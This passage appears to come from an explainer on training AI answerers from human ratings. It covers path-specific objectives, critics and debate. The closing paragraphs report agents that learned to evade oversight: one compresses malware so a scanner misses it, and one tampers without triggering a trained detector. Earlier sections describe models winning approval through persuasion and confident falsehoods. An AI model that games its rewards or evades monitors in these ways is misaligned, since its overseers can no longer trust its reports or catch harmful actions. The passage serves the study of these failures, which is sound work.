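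Paid annotation already has some of this separation, since annotators score answers that no driver acts on. The method could help more where users rate replies during a long conversation, because the model would no longer get higher ratings by putting them in a generous mood. The model could still get higher ratings by giving a convincing wrong diagnosis.

### Leaving belief out of the objective

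A developer might try to remove the part of the reward that comes from influencing the rater's beliefs. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes how to train a system on only some of the routes by which its actions affect its reward. The paper calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose, and gives a person's political beliefs as a possible example. The system earns reward for an action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

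In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates the value of the short way as if the person were still standing there, gets zero, and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way, because it responds to where the person is but gains nothing by moving them.

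This calculation is easier for a single answer because one-step effects can be measured by experiment, whereas measuring the effect along one route over many steps generally requires further assumptions. But in the diagram of a rated answer, every route from the answer to the rating runs through the rater's belief. If the developer fixes the belief at what it would have been after, say, a blank reply, then every answer gets the score of a blank reply, whether it is a confident falsehood, a hedged truth or irrelevant text, and the model has nothing to learn from the ratings.

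Some signal can be recovered by evaluating answers in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. For example, a program might check the arithmetic in an answer or confirm that a cited page exists. Training on those checks alone wouldn't reward persuasion, but it also wouldn't reward being right about anything the checks don't cover.

The developer could instead hold only part of the annotator's belief fixed. For example, the annotator could score each answer by what they believed about brakes before reading it. They could still mark down an answer that contradicts itself. But if they had never heard that gravel can lodge behind a disc, the true answer would seem as far-fetched as a false one. Informing and persuading both work by changing beliefs, so an objective that leaves out all such changes rewards neither.

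Farquhar and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects are harmless, a condition they call stability. They tested the path-specific objective in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. It slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and interests drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random. A question-answering system with no incentive to influence beliefs would still influence them every time somebody read an answer.

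### Giving the rater help

The remaining approach keeps both arrows and tries to raise the catch rate. In the worn-pads example, the confident false answer scores higher with an annotator who catches 15% of errors. If another model reads the answer first and adds the note "the question mentions a gravel road", and the catch rate rises to 40%, the honest answer scores higher. One line of criticism is enough here because the annotator knows what gravel can do and had only overlooked the clue.

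In debate, the critic also competes for the reward. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, and in the version that Everitt and colleagues describe, two systems each propose an answer and argue that their own is better. The system that convinces the user earns the reward. The reward can be given before the truth is known, so debate suits questions like the one about the climate in 100 years. Everitt and colleagues call debate a powerful way for the user to find flaws in an answer, but add that nothing guarantees the winning answer is correct.

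In the diagram, debate keeps the chain from answer to belief to reward and adds a second chain from the opponent, so each system still gains by convincing the judge. The whole proposal depends on the hope that it is easier to expose a false claim than to make a true one look false.

Suppose an opponent raises the catch rate for the false answer about pads to 60%, so that its average approval is 0.42. The honest answer also faces an opponent, who can point out that stones are rare and argue that a system gives a hedged diagnosis when it doesn't know. If that lowers approval of the honest answer from 0.70 to 0.40, the false answer still wins, although the judge now catches most errors. The outcome depends on how much approval each answer loses.

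The judge's own impression is a poor guide to whether criticism has helped, because criticism can make people more accurate or only more certain. Added certainty alone makes it harder for honesty to win. If an annotator who misses an error approves the answer 95% of the time instead of 90%, the catch rate needed for honesty to win rises from 25% to about 29%. Listeners in the 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues seem to have caught few inaccurate claims, so a judge's report that a debate was helpful would be little evidence that it was. A proper test has to use questions with known answers, withhold those answers from the judge, and count right verdicts separately from confident ones. The persuasion experiments are not such a test, because only one side argued with each listener.

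The number of claims is also a problem. If a system makes dozens, an opponent who rebuts them one at a time adds at least as many, and a judge with only minutes per question can't weigh them all.

A critic may also stop working once training begins. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues say that better oversight may not enable experts to understand every strategy that training finds. They imagine a profit-seeking agent that sends out malicious software, which a scanner catches. If the scanner's verdicts become part of the reward, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

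Uesato and colleagues saw something similar in the room with the apples. They trained a detector on labeled examples of tampering and tested it on an ordinary agent whose episodes were not in the training data. It caught every episode with tampering. Then they trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector flagged tampering, and ended the episode when the detector put the probability of tampering above 50%. The agent learned to spin between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.
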